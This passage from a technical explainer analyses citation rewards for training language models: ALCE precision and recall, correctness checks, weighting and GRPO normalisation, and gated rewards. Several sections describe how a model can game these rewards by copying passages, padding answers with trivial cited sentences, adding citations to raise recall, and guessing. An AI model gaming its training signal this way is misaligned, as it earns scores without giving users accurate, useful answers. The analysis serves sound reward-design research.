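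How often the checker is right when it reports a fault also depends on how common faults are. The precision figures imply that about 35 percent of the sampled citations were irrelevant by the annotators' standard, and that ALCE wrongly rejected about 21 percent of the acceptable ones. Suppose training reduces irrelevant citations to 10 percent while the checker's error rates stay the same. Among 1,000 citations, ALCE would correctly reject about 76 of the 100 irrelevant ones and wrongly reject about 192 of the 900 acceptable ones, so 28 percent of its rejections would be right, down from 66 percent. A penalty that is useful early in training can therefore become mostly noise later, although the actual error rates may change as the model's writing changes.

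The annotators also saw the question, whereas TRUE receives only the sentence and the passages. A sentence such as "It ended in 1783" may be clear to someone who has read the question, but TRUE must infer what "it" refers to.

*TracSum* (2025), a benchmark for summaries of medical research with sentence-level citations, used TRUE to score both the claims in a summary and its citations. The scores agreed moderately with human judgements, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.612 (1 would mean that the two put the summaries in the same order). In one example, TRUE rejected one of three claims because of the detail "533 patients", although the figure was in the reference text, so the claim score fell from 100 to 66.7 percent. These correlations are not comparable with ALCE's accuracy figures, but they come from newer models and specialised texts, which ALCE's validation did not cover.

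### What each score leaves out

Citation recall doesn't penalize unnecessary citations. If the checker is accurate, adding an irrelevant passage to a sufficient one doesn't change its result. An extra passage may even supply a missing detail, so a model trained on recall alone could learn to attach three citations to every sentence. In the worked example, citing the passage about Africa doesn't affect recall, but a reader who opens that passage wastes time.

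Citation precision does not penalize uncited sentences. If a model wrote ten sentences and cited a supporting source only for the first, its precision would be 1 and its recall 1/10. Liu and colleagues found similar gaps between precision and recall in 2023, when they had people judge four search products. YouChat had a precision of 63.6 percent and a recall of 11.1 percent, so most of its citations were sound, but nearly nine in ten of its sentences lacked full support. Bing Chat had the highest precision, 89.5 percent, but its recall of 58.7 percent was lower than that of Perplexity and NeevaAI.

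Using both scores discourages both habits. But recall counts every sentence equally, so even a sentence like "I'm happy to help" lowers the score unless a citation supports it. Gao and colleagues accepted this because almost every sentence in their models' answers contained information that needed a source.

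## The answer-quality score and why citation scores need it

A model can earn nearly perfect citation scores by copying a passage and citing it, even if the passage doesn't answer the question. Gao and colleagues tried this on ASQA, the set of ambiguous factual questions in ALCE. In one test they used the search program's entire top-ranked passage as the answer, and in another they used only its first two sentences.

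| Answer | Fluency | Correctness | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with five passages | 66.6 | 40.4 | 73.6 |
| Whole top passage | 20.8 | 35.1 | 99.4 |
| First two sentences of it | 67.2 | 18.9 | 98.7 |

Citation precision was the same as recall for both copies. The two-sentence copy reads well but contains fewer than half as many of the expected facts as ChatGPT's answers. The whole-passage copy loses only about five points of correctness, so fluency is the only score that clearly shows its weakness.

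The fluency score comes from MAUVE, a program that compares a set of model answers with a set of human ones. Gao and colleagues attribute the copied passages' low score to their length, since a passage has 100 words and the human answers average 65. They use MAUVE mainly as a sanity check because it is sensitive to length and style. Huang and colleagues left fluency out of their reward, so nothing in it directly penalises copying a whole passage. They noticed that their model stuck more closely to the passages' wording after training, but its fluency score on ASQA rose from 62.1 to 89.1, which suggests that it hadn't started to return whole passages.

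### Scoring correctness against expected facts

Each ASQA question comes with a key information list of short answers and their alternative forms. The scoring program searches the model's answer for each one as an exact string and reports the share it finds. This method takes little compute and is repeatable, but it is crude. If the list contains "July 2, 1776", the program accepts "Congress did not declare independence on July 2, 1776" but rejects "The second of July 1776" unless the list includes that wording. Wrong dates are not penalized as long as the right ones also appear, so extra guesses can raise the score but never lower it.

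Questions in QAMPARI, the second question set, have lists as answers, such as the films an actor has appeared in. Each question has 13 correct items on average, but an answer with five of them gets full recall, because users often want only a few examples. Gao and colleagues also measure the share of listed items that are correct, which exposes guessing. Huang and colleagues' correctness reward gives credit for correct items and takes some away if there are fewer than five, but it does not penalize wrong items.

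Exact matching doesn't work for ELI5, a set of mostly "how" and "why" questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Each question has one long human answer as its reference. Earlier researchers scored answers with ROUGE, which measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with the reference. Copying the top search result scores 19.1 and ChatGPT scores 20.6, so ROUGE hardly distinguishes them.

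Gao and colleagues instead had InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, extract three short claims from each reference answer. TRUE then checked whether the model's answer entailed each claim. ChatGPT's answers entailed 12.0 percent of the claims and the copied passage entailed 3.0 percent, a much clearer difference.

They checked both steps by hand on 40 questions. Of the 120 generated claims, 112 were relevant and faithful to the reference. TRUE correctly classified whether an answer contained a claim for 80.0 percent of 120 pairs. That accuracy may be less impressive than it sounds, because if only about one pair in eight was a true match, as ChatGPT's score would suggest, always answering "no" would be right more often. Three claims also can't cover every good answer to an open question, so a sound explanation that differs from the Reddit answer may score zero.

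Correctness is itself a proxy for usefulness, which is hard to measure automatically. Gao and colleagues also had people rate the helpfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. On ASQA, the average ratings ranged only from 3.7 to 3.9, although correctness was 40.4 for ChatGPT and 31.9 for Vicuna-13B. The raters saw the question and the answer but no list of expected facts, so they may not have noticed missing facts.

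### When both scores use the same checker

On ELI5, TRUE computes both the correctness score and the citation scores. For correctness, the premise is the whole answer instead of the cited text, and the hypothesis is an expected claim.

One kind of checker error can therefore raise both scores. Suppose the checker ignored the difference between "some", "most" and "all". A passage states that some lenders count deferred student loans as debt, the answer claims that most do, and the expected claim is that all do. The checker would wrongly conclude that the passage supports the answer and that the answer contains the expected claim. A model that learned to write such sentences would appear to improve in both answer quality and citation support.

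String matching on ASQA and QAMPARI makes different mistakes from the citation check. A sentence that wrongly passes the citation check doesn't raise the correctness score unless it contains an expected string. For reinforcement learning, Huang and colleagues replaced TRUE with a smaller and faster NLI model, but the ELI5 reward still used the same model to check both correctness and citations.

### Training with one score left out

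Huang and colleagues tested what each half of the reward contributes. They first trained LLaMA-2-7B, a small open model from 2023, on ChatGPT's cited answers. They then applied rejection sampling with the full reward, with correctness alone, or with the two citation scores alone, training a separate model for each question set.

| Reward | ASQA correctness | ASQA citation recall | QAMPARI correctness | QAMPARI citation recall | ELI5 correctness | ELI5 citation recall |
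|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.84 | 69.30 | 17.66 | 16.14 | 12.77 | 49.37 |
| Correctness and citations | 40.24 | 77.65 | 17.48 | 20.62 | 11.87 | 61.27 |
| Correctness only | 41.29 | 49.51 | 23.12 | 15.99 | 13.60 | 41.06 |
| Citations only | 39.79 | 79.42 | 12.62 | 20.31 | 11.17 | 62.92 |

Training on correctness alone damaged the citations. Citation recall on ASQA ended about 20 points below its level before training and 28 points below the result with the full reward. The answers also grew longer, averaging 15.3 tokens on QAMPARI compared with 11.2 under the full reward, and a smaller share of the listed items was correct (18.1 against 20.7 percent). The model was evidently guessing more, which the reward did not discourage.

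The effect of training on citations alone depended on the questions. On ASQA, correctness was less than half a point lower than with the full reward and about five points higher than the starting model's. This may be because the five retrieved passages contained 58 percent of the expected answers, so a model that stayed close to the passages would often state the right facts. On QAMPARI, the passages contained only 21 percent, and correctness fell from 17.66 to 12.62. Dropping the correctness score from the full reward did not improve citation recall on QAMPARI.

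The QAMPARI result is more striking because the citation check there already partly accounts for the question. A list item such as a film title isn't a full sentence, so the program puts the question in front of it before checking whether the passage supports it. The citation scores still couldn't replace a correctness score.

Answer quality and citation support can also conflict directly. A model may know a correct fact that none of its passages contains, and stating it raises correctness but lowers citation recall. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer the ELI5 questions from memory, then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence. Correctness was 18.6 percent, compared with 12.0 percent when the model wrote from passages, but citation recall fell from 51.1 to 15.5 percent. Even training with the full reward of Huang and colleagues lowered correctness on ELI5 by about a point while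 improving citations.

The large differences in the ablation are convincing, but those of less than a point could be due to chance. Huang and colleagues ran the ablation only with rejection sampling. They also always kept or removed the two citation scores together, so the ablation doesn't show what recall or precision contributes by itself.

### Scoring answers without a reference

Many questions that people ask research agents have no key information list. For these, the quality score has to come from a preference model, a language model acting as judge, or a rubric, which is a list of criteria that a judge applies one at a time.

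Shao and colleagues used rubrics to train DR Tulu. A judge model gives the answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion, and the rubric score is

score = (w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + …) / (sum of the positive weights),

where Jₖ is the judge's mark on criterion k and wₖ is its weight. Negative weights mark faults. Suppose a rubric has two positive criteria with weight 1 and a criterion for copying with weight −1. An answer that meets the first criterion fully and the second by half scores 1.5/2 = 0.75. If it also copies its sources, it scores 0.5/2 = 0.25.

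Before training, a language model uses web search results to write criteria for each question. During training, it compares the agent's different answers to each question and adds criteria that separate the better ones from the worse. Shao and colleagues say the added criteria can penalise faults such as verbatim copying to raise citation precision. Such a criterion would penalise copying as the fluency score does in ALCE's copying test. However, they demonstrated the method on a different fault. In a small experiment with one question, added criteria reduced the number of answers that contained irrelevant Python code.

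It matters how specific the criteria are, because an answer can meet a vague criterion, such as "discuss benchmarks", with a passing mention. A criterion that names the benchmarks works much like an item on a key information list. Of the criteria written after a search, 56 percent stated a particular fact that the answer should contain, compared with 22 percent of those a model wrote from memory.

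Shao and colleagues compared the options in short training runs with fixed rubrics. The starting model averaged 54.7 points on four benchmarks. Training with one general grading instruction for every question raised the average to 54.8, with criteria written from memory to 55.6, and with criteria written after a search to 56.7. The last gain came entirely from a benchmark of questions about scientific literature, which also scores citations. On the other three benchmarks together, the model did slightly worse than before.

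A judge that gives a whole report one number may also fail to distinguish between reports. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a test of reward models on long research reports, found that when reports are scored individually, the scores tend to bunch together unless the judge has detailed criteria that it can verify. With GRPO, a quality score that is the same for every answer in a group has no effect on training. The citation scores alone then determine which answers the training favours, and the quality score does nothing to prevent copying.

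### How citation preferences get back in

Adding a citation doesn't change which facts an answer contains, so it has little effect on a score based on a key information list. But a judge or preference model that sees the citations may respond to them, so the quality score can reward citations a second time, by a different standard. If the citation checker takes off 0.2 for an irrelevant citation but the judge adds 0.1 because the answer looks better sourced, the net penalty is half of what the developers intended.

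This response can be strong. When Hou and colleagues scrambled the cited titles in answers that a judge had preferred in both presentation orders, 36 to 46 percent of those answers lost in at least one order, depending on the judge. With wrong publication years, 37 to 67 percent did. Some response was appropriate because the prompt mentioned citations, but a score meant to measure only the content should not have changed.

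Judges can also miss serious faults. *DeepResearch RewardBench* describes a category of judge errors, covering 7.7 percent of cases, in which the judge overlooked or tolerated missing or fictional references, often because precise figures misled it. Judges can also mark an answer down for a citation without good reason. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a paper on how research ideas develop, reports a pilot test in which the judge took a citation as a sign that an idea was unoriginal.

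Rubrics reduce the problem if the judge sticks to the criterion. Shao and colleagues tell their judge to assess only the specified aspect of the answer. They don't mention citations in the prompt, though, and some criteria may concern sources. They continued one training run with and without the separate citation reward, and the two versions performed about equally well. The rubrics may already have rewarded good citations, but the model had also learned from GPT-5's examples how to cite before reinforcement learning began.

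Telling a judge to ignore citations may have little effect. When Hou and colleagues added an instruction meant to reduce the judges' preference for long answers, at least 97 percent of the decisions stayed the same.

Removing the citations before scoring an answer's quality would be more reliable. To test this, researchers could have a judge score the same answers with and without citations, then compare both rankings with expert judgements of the content. Hou and colleagues removed citations only to measure how much content two answers shared, and Huang and colleagues removed them only to compute fluency, so neither study made this comparison.

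Removing a bracketed citation number leaves the sentence intact, but removing the citation from "Li et al. (2025) found that larger models did better" means rewriting the sentence, and the new wording could affect the score. Without citations, the judge also couldn't reward a careful choice of sources, which the citation scores don't measure.

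## Combining the scores into one training signal

Huang and colleagues combine correctness and citation support by adding up a reward or penalty of fixed size w for each key item, sentence and citation.

### Adding up the checks

If the key information list has t items and the answer contains h of them, the three parts of the reward are:

- correctness: R₁ = w · h − w · (t − h)
- citation recall: R₂ = w · (supported sentences − unsupported sentences)
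- citation precision: R₃ = w · (precise citations − imprecise citations)

The total is R = R₁ + R₂ + R₃, with w = 0.2 throughout. The checks are the same as in ALCE, but the reward depends on counts rather than proportions. Six supported sentences out of six earn twice as much reward as three out of three, even though citation recall is 1 in both cases.

On QAMPARI, the correctness reward is w · h − w · max(min(t, 5) − h, 0), so the penalty for missing items ends once the answer has five correct ones. If the key lists 13 correct items, an answer that finds five earns 1.0, while the ordinary formula would give it −0.6. Each item in the answer also counts as a sentence under R₂, so an unsupported guess loses 0.2, and another 0.2 if it carries a citation.

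The three-sentence answer about American independence, used above to illustrate ALCE's scores, also shows how the parts add up. If the key information list contains July 1776, September 1783 and October 1781, when the British surrendered at Yorktown, the answer includes two of the three items and omits the surrender, so R₁ = 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. Two sentences are supported and the uncited one isn't, so R₂ is also 0.2. Two citations are precise and the one to the passage about Africa isn't, so R₃ is 0.2 and the total is 0.6.

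### Choosing sentences and rewarding tokens

For rejection sampling, Huang and colleagues apply this reward after every sentence, using beam search. The program keeps eight partial answers at a time. The model writes two possible next sentences for each, and the program computes R for all 16 extended answers and keeps the best eight. The search ends when all the answers are complete or have reached five sentences (ten on QAMPARI). The researchers then fine-tune the model on the highest-scoring answer. The holistic version generates 16 complete answers and keeps the best one.

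Beam search can keep a good opening and discard a bad continuation, whereas the holistic version can only accept or reject the whole answer. But beam search can also discard an answer too early. An uncited introductory sentence lowers the score by 0.2 and a supported sentence with one citation raises it by 0.4, so an answer that starts with an introduction is 0.6 behind after one step, even if it would have ended up better.

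For PPO, each reward goes on the token where the answer, sentence or citation ends, and a KL penalty of β · log(P_now / P_start), with β = 0.3, applies at every token. The rewards in the example, from left to right, are 0.2 and 0.2 in the first sentence; 0.2, −0.2 and 0.2 in the second; −0.2 at the end of the third; and 0.2 at the end of the text.

Later rewards are not discounted. Ignoring the KL penalty, the rewards still to come for a token in the uncited third sentence therefore sum to −0.2 + 0.2 = 0. In the holistic version, they sum to 0.6 for every token in the answer, so the value model has to learn which sentences were responsible for the total.

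The KL penalty is large compared with these rewards. If training doubles the probability of a token, the penalty at that token is 0.3 · ln 2, or about 0.21, which cancels the reward for one sound citation. Doubling every weight w would shift the balance between reward and penalty as much as halving β. In rejection sampling, only the ratios between the weights matter, because the program uses R only to rank answers.

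### What each edit is worth

The formula determines how much a model would gain or lose by changing its answer, assuming that the checker makes no mistakes. The table gives the changes for the three-sentence example. It also shows two alternatives to the sum. One is the mean of correctness, citation recall and citation precision, each measured as a share. The other is the F1 score of the two citation measures:

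F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

| Edit | Sum of rewards | Mean of the three shares | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting value) | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Drop the useless citation | +0.2 | +0.11 | +0.13 |
| Add a second sufficient source to the first sentence | +0.2 | +0.03 | +0.04 |
| Append a trivial supported sentence with one citation | +0.4 | +0.06 | +0.08 |
| Delete the uncited sentence | +0.2 | +0.11 | +0.13 |
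| Delete the uncited sentence if it held one of the two key items | −0.2 | 0 | +0.13 |
| Remove every citation | −1.0 | −0.44 | −0.67 |

These figures are calculated from the formulas, not observed in models. Under the sum, adding a source that the reader doesn't need raises the reward as much as removing a useless one. Padding raises it even more. Each trivial supported sentence adds 0.4, however many the answer already has, so ten would add 4.0, while all three key items together can add only 0.6. Huang and colleagues limited answers to 200 tokens, which leaves little room for padding. Under the mean of the shares, no amount of padding could add more than 0.22.

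Shares have the opposite weakness of favouring short answers. If the model kept only its first sentence, the answer would lose a key date, yet the mean would rise from 0.67 to 0.78. The sum would fall from 0.6 to 0.2.

The F1 score stays close to the lower of its two inputs. The search product YouChat has a precision of 63.6 percent and a recall of 11.1 percent, which gives an ordinary mean of about 37 percent and an F1 score of about 19 percent. At these values, a small gain in recall raises F1 about 33 times as much as an equal gain in precision. Shao and colleagues compute an F1 score for each claim and average over the claims, which also limits how much padding can raise the score.

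Citation F1 doesn't measure whether an answer is correct, so the reward needs a separate term for correctness. *Can Group Relative Policy Optimization Improve Thai Legal Reasoning and Question Answering?* (2025) tested a reward for citations alone. Training with this reward improved citation F1 on familiar legal questions, but the answers covered less of the expected content than before.

The sum also encourages some guessing. Adding a citation to the uncited sentence gains 0.6 if the passage supports it (0.4 for the sentence and 0.2 for the citation) and loses 0.2 if it doesn't. A model therefore gains on average by citing any passage with more than a one-in-four chance of passing the check. Stating a missing key fact from memory, without a citation, gains 0.4 for correctness and loses 0.2 for the unsupported sentence.

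In a related task, training increased a model's citations but lowered their precision. *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (2026) describes a model that answers questions about document images and cites regions of them as evidence. After GRPO training, it cited 4.6 regions per answer, up from 2.1. Recall rose from 39.9 to 51.3 percent, but precision fell from 37.6 to 26.5 percent. When the researchers cut its citations back to the original number, the gain in recall disappeared. The reward differed from Huang and colleagues', so the result doesn't confirm the figures in the table, but it shows that a model can raise recall mainly by citing more.

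### Choosing the weights

Equal weights don't give the three parts equal influence. With three key items, the correctness reward can range only from −0.6 to 0.6, while ten supported sentences, each with two sound citations, earn a total of 6.0 for citation support. Huang and colleagues chose their weights by trial. On ExpertQA, a set of specialist questions, their model cited better than ChatGPT but covered fewer of the expected claims, and they suspected too little weight on correctness was one reason.

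Separate weights also change how much guessing is worthwhile. If w₂ is the weight on sentences and w₃ the weight on citations, citing a passage for an uncited sentence pays on average when the chance of support exceeds

w₃ / (2w₂ + 2w₃).

Doubling w₃ alone raises the threshold from one in four to one in three.

Other projects have chosen very different weights. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) uses weights of 1.0 for the answer's F1 score, 0.5 for citation F1, 0.3 for use of the context and 0.1 for format. *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue* (2026) adds 5.0 for a correct citation and subtracts 5.0 for a wrong one. Its largest weight, 10.0, is a penalty for citation numbers higher than the number of passages supplied. The public ALCE script is more lenient with such citations.

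### Normalising the sum or its parts

With GRPO, the weights chosen for the parts of the reward may not match their influence on the advantage. The parts are usually added up, and the total is then normalised within the group of answers to the same question. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that the parts which vary most then dominate. For large groups and uncorrelated parts, the correlation between part i and the advantage is σᵢ / σ, where σᵢ is the standard deviation of that part and σ is that of the total. If correctness has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the citation reward has one of 0.6, the standard deviation of the total is 0.63. The advantage then has a correlation of 0.32 with correctness and 0.95 with the citation reward.

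Their remedy is to normalise each part within the group before adding:

advantage = (R₁ − mean of R₁) / (std of R₁) + (R₂ − mean of R₂) / (std of R₂) + …

When each reward is normalised separately, K uncorrelated rewards each have a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, or 0.71 if there are two. Multiplying one reward by ten no longer makes a difference. In a translation experiment, a small Llama model trained with ordinary GRPO learned to write simple English, which scored highly on the reward for readable Japanese, but with separate normalisation it wrote Japanese.

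*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same separate normalisation, then normalises the combined advantages again across the whole training batch. The method is meant to preserve distinctions that GRPO loses. Suppose two answers each get two yes-or-no scores, one for correctness and one for citations. If one answer fails both and the other passes one, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. If the better answer passes both, GRPO gives the same advantages, while GDPO gives −1.41 and +1.41 before the batch-wide normalisation.

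The next table applies both methods to four answers under Huang and colleagues' reward. The question has three key items. Every sentence in the answers has support and one sound citation, so each sentence earns 0.4 for citation support.

| Answer | Correctness | Citation support | Advantage if summed first | Advantage if normalised separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: three key items, one sentence | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.96 | −0.18 |
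| B: three key items, three sentences | 0.6 | 1.2 | +0.58 | +0.73 |
| C: one key item, three sentences | −0.2 | 1.2 | −0.96 | −0.81 |
| D: no key items, seven sentences | −0.6 | 2.8 | +1.35 | +0.26 |

Summing first gives A and C the same advantage, although A has all the expected facts and C has only one. It also favours D, which has none of them. Separate normalisation puts B first, but D still has a positive advantage, so training would make it more likely.

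The result also depends on how the reward is divided into parts. The table treats citation support as one part. If developers normalised citation recall and precision separately, citations would contribute two parts and correctness one, and D would again come first, with +1.86 against +0.50 for B. Giving each citation part half the weight of correctness restores the figures in the table. *CorrGRPO* (2026) proposes a correction for correlated rewards, but its version for GDPO multiplies every advantage in the batch by the same factor, so D would still come first.

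GDPO still fails to distinguish between some answers. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three answers score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other. The totals are equal, so GRPO gives no advantage to any answer. With equal weights, GDPO doesn't either, because the normalised values for the two rewards are exact opposites and add up to zero. Liu and colleagues claim that GDPO's advantages would not be zero, which is true of each reward separately but not of this sum.

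The experiments with GDPO covered tool use, mathematics and programming, not citations. In five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, average tool-use accuracy was 32.8 percent with GDPO and 30.2 percent with GRPO. *Two is better than one* (2026) varied only whether the rewards were normalised before or after they were summed, keeping the prompts, optimizer and random seeds the same. Accuracy stayed at its peak through training when the rewards were normalised first, but peaked early and then gradually fell when they were summed first. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) later used GDPO to train a model that searches for evidence.

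*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book based on its author's own training logs, reports the opposite result. Normalising five rewards separately failed because it diluted the correctness signal, and none of three variants did better than the existing method. One variant ran out of memory and another crashed or became unstable, so the logs are weak evidence against separate normalisation in general. They are consistent with the example above, where adding other components reduces the influence of correctness.

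### When small differences become large

Dividing by the standard deviation causes another problem when answers hardly differ. Suppose four answers are all correct, three have perfect citations, and the checker wrongly rejects one citation in the fourth. With summed rewards, the fourth answer has an advantage of −1.73 and the others +0.58 each. These advantages are the same whether the citation reward has a weight of 1 or 0.01, because the weight cancels in the division.

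*Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives this cancellation for groups in which every answer ties on the main reward. It also occurred in practice in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), where agents received a small extra reward at each step for making predictions. Varying the size of that reward tenfold hardly changed the largest advantages, and training collapsed every time. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that dividing by a small spread makes the updates noisier. For citation rewards, the checker's mistakes would matter most on questions where the answers are otherwise nearly equal.

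Developers can subtract the group mean and skip the division. A small weight then remains small, but the model may learn nothing from it. When Liu and colleagues tried this on the tool-use task, none of the model's outputs had the correct format after training, compared with 76 percent under ordinary GRPO. GDPO is a compromise. It applies the weights after normalising each part, so a citation weight of 0.1 still reduces the influence of citations relative to questions on which correctness varies. But within a group, a trivial difference in citation scores still counts as much as a large one.

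Weights can also change during training. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) adds a factor to GDPO that shifts weight away from objectives the model has nearly mastered. This could suit citation precision, because once irrelevant citations become rare, a larger share of the checker's rejections are wrong.

All these versions can still give every token in an answer the same advantage. *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) combines group normalisation with rewards for particular parts of the text. Its model adds, drops and links pieces of evidence before answering. Each action's advantage is calculated relative only to actions of the same kind in the group, then assigned to the tokens that produced the action. A citation system could treat sentences and citations as separate kinds of action, which would bring Huang and colleagues' placement of rewards on specific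 tokens to GRPO.

### Rewarding citations only in correct answers

A weighted sum lets good citations make up for a wrong answer. A gated reward doesn't, because it counts citations only if the answer is correct or reaches a set level of correctness. *Chaining the Evidence* uses the formula

reward = (1 − α) · C + α · C · S,

where C is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. S is the share of required facts that the cited pages support and that connect to the answer, divided by the highest such share in the group. With α = 0.3, a wrong answer earns 0 however good its citations are. A correct answer with half the best citation score in its group earns 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85. The score checks each fact against all the cited pages together, so extra pages can only help. To discourage mass citation, the program reads at most 20 of them.

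The gate made a large difference in tests with a 4-billion-parameter search agent. The table gives the agent's average accuracy on four benchmarks of difficult search questions.

| Reward | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Correct answer only (α = 0) | 28.7 |
| Gated citations, α = 0.1 | 30.8 |
| Gated citations, α = 0.3 | 36.6 |
| Gated citations, α = 0.5 | 32.4 |
| Citation reward for all answers | 27.1 |

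Rewarding citations in every answer was worse than not rewarding them at all. When few or none of the answers in a group are correct, a wrong answer with good citations can have a positive advantage, and training then makes that answer more likely. This happens often early in training. With the gate, if every answer in a group is wrong, they all score 0 and the group has no effect on training.

Liu and colleagues found that a gate can also work when changing the weights does not. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems within 4,000 tokens. The model learned brevity more easily than correctness, and halving the weight on brevity hardly changed how often answers ran over the limit. When they then rewarded brevity only in correct answers, accuracy with GDPO on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 53.1 to 57.7 percent, but the share of overlong answers also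 rose, from 0.2 to 12.3 percent. Citation support may likewise be easier to learn than correctness, since copying a passage earns nearly perfect citation scores.

Long answers are usually partly correct, so a gate for them needs a threshold. In the independence example, a threshold of two key items out of three leaves the reward at 0.6. If the uncited sentence held one of those items, deleting it would close the gate and lose 0.8 instead of 0.2. Requiring all three items would reduce the reward to 0.2 and give the model no incentive to improve its citations until it found the missing date. On QAMPARI and ELI5, where correctness scores are usually below 20 percent, a high threshold would leave the citation checks unused for most answers. Errors in the correctness score would also matter more, because an unexpected wording of a date could cancel the whole citation reward. Even with the gate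 open, each trivial supported sentence would add 0.4.

A gate can also give an answer with a factual error a higher reward than the same answer without the error if the citation reward can be negative, as in Huang and colleagues' scheme. Without citations, the three-sentence answer has two key items and earns 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. If one of its dates were wrong, the answer would fall below the threshold of two items, the gate would remove the citation penalty, and the reward would rise to −0.2. *Chaining the Evidence* avoids this because its citation score is never below zero.

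## What the experiments show about separate rewards

Huang and colleagues made the most direct comparison of fine-grained and holistic rewards for citations. Their 2024 results come from an earlier generation of models, since they trained LLaMA-2-7B, from 2023, and compared it with the March 2023 version of ChatGPT. The comparison is still useful because later projects changed other parts of the training.

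### Two versions of the same reward

Huang and colleagues first taught LLaMA-2-7B to cite by fine-tuning it on ChatGPT's answers to about 3,000 questions, split evenly among the ASQA, QAMPARI and ELI5 datasets. They then trained it further with rejection sampling, with reinforcement learning (PPO), or with rejection sampling followed by PPO. They ran each procedure once with the fine-grained reward and once with the holistic one, then tested the models on about 3,000 new questions from the same datasets.

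Rejection sampling followed by PPO gave the best citations. The table compares the two rewards under that procedure, first for one model trained on all three question sets and then for models trained on one set each. All figures are percentages.

| Measure | Together, holistic | Together, fine-grained | One set each, holistic | One set each, fine-grained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA correctness | 37.33 | 40.05 | 37.72 | 41.33 |
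| ASQA citation recall | 74.86 | 77.83 | 78.47 | 79.71 |
| ASQA citation precision | 69.37 | 76.33 | 73.19 | 77.90 |
| QAMPARI answer recall | 15.02 | 16.65 | 17.58 | 15.76 |
| QAMPARI answer precision | 15.67 | 19.54 | 20.74 | 21.60 |
| QAMPARI citation recall | 16.82 | 19.50 | 21.25 | 21.36 |
| QAMPARI citation precision | 18.09 | 20.03 | 21.61 | 21.92 |
| ELI5 correctness | 11.21 | 11.54 | 11.30 | 11.47 |
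| ELI5 citation recall | 55.62 | 60.86 | 56.67 | 63.45 |
| ELI5 citation precision | 50.58 | 60.23 | 53.69 | 59.96 |

With one model for all three sets, the fine-grained version led on all ten measures. Its largest leads were 7.0 points on ASQA and 9.7 on ELI5, both in citation precision. It led in correctness by 2.7 points on ASQA but only 0.3 on ELI5.

Training a model for each dataset narrowed seven of the ten leads and reversed one, on QAMPARI, where the holistic version found more of the expected answers. Huang and colleagues averaged three PPO runs for the jointly trained models but ran PPO only once for the models trained on a single dataset, so a lead of a tenth of a point in the last two columns could easily be chance.

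The gains in correctness were also uneven. The jointly trained fine-grained model improved from 35.56 to 40.05 percent on ASQA but fell slightly on the other two sets, from 17.26 to 16.65 percent in answer recall on QAMPARI and from 12.03 to 11.54 percent on ELI5. On ASQA, the model seems to have become better at finding answers in its passages. It stated 67.7 percent of the expected answers that the passages contained before reward training, 70.2 percent after training with the holistic reward, and 74.1 percent after training with the fine-grained rewards.

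### How much of the lead came from placement

The fine-grained version's lead in citation quality depended heavily on the training procedure. The next table gives that lead in percentage points for the jointly trained models.

| Procedure | ASQA citation recall | ASQA citation precision | ELI5 citation recall | ELI5 citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO only | +0.5 | +2.3 | −0.5 | +1.8 |
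| Rejection sampling only | +1.9 | +5.9 | +4.7 | +6.1 |
| Both | +3.0 | +7.0 | +5.2 | +9.7 |

The PPO comparison is cleaner because its two versions differed only in which tokens received the reward. That change alone improved citation precision by about two points and hardly affected recall. This benefit on cited answers was small, whereas sentence-level rewards had made a clear difference in the toxicity experiment of Wu and colleagues.

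In rejection sampling, the fine-grained version also used the sentence-by-sentence beam search, while the holistic version chose among complete answers. The fine-grained version's lead in the second row is therefore evidence for checking an answer while the model writes it. A developer could use the same search with any score that works on unfinished answers.

Neither comparison involved preference labels, since the holistic reward was the sum of the same automatic scores. For developers who already have an entailment checker, the study shows that applying it sentence by sentence helps. It doesn't show whether adding a checker would help developers who have only preference labels, because a reward fitted to preferences might rank the same answers quite differently.

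### The same checker as teacher and examiner

TRUE selected the answers for rejection sampling and also graded the trained models, so its errors may account for some of the measured gain. Both versions had this advantage, but the beam search probably had more of it because it used TRUE after every sentence and so had more chances to pick up TRUE's errors. This could have widened the measured lead.

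The PPO results are smaller but more convincing, because the reward came from a different checker than TRUE, which was used for grading. Fine-grained PPO alone raised citation precision from 68.0 to 72.4 percent on ASQA and from 45.7 to 51.1 percent on ELI5. These gains can't come from errors peculiar to TRUE, though they could still come partly from errors that both checkers make.

People played almost no part in the evaluation. The researchers read 30 answers to classify the remaining citation errors, but all 30 came from the fine-grained version trained with both procedures, so this inspection can't show whether a reader would find that version's citations better than those of the holistic version.

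Results on ExpertQA, which the models had not seen in training, are some evidence that the improvement wasn't tied to familiar questions. On an automatic measure similar to citation recall, 66.1 percent of the fine-grained version's sentences were supported, compared with 59.4 percent for the holistic version and 57.0 percent for ChatGPT. Factual precision, measured by a separate program, was nearly the same for both trained versions, at about 84 percent.

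However, the fine-grained version wrote only 6,256 sentences in reply to the 2,169 questions, while the holistic version wrote 8,012. Multiplying these totals by the shares of supported sentences gives roughly 4,140 supported sentences for the fine-grained version and 4,760 for the holistic one. The fine-grained version also wrote fewer unsupported sentences, about 2,120 compared with 3,250. It was more selective, but it left out some supported material too. Whether that is an improvement depends on how useful the missing sentences were, which a support score can't measure.

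### A comparison with people's preferences

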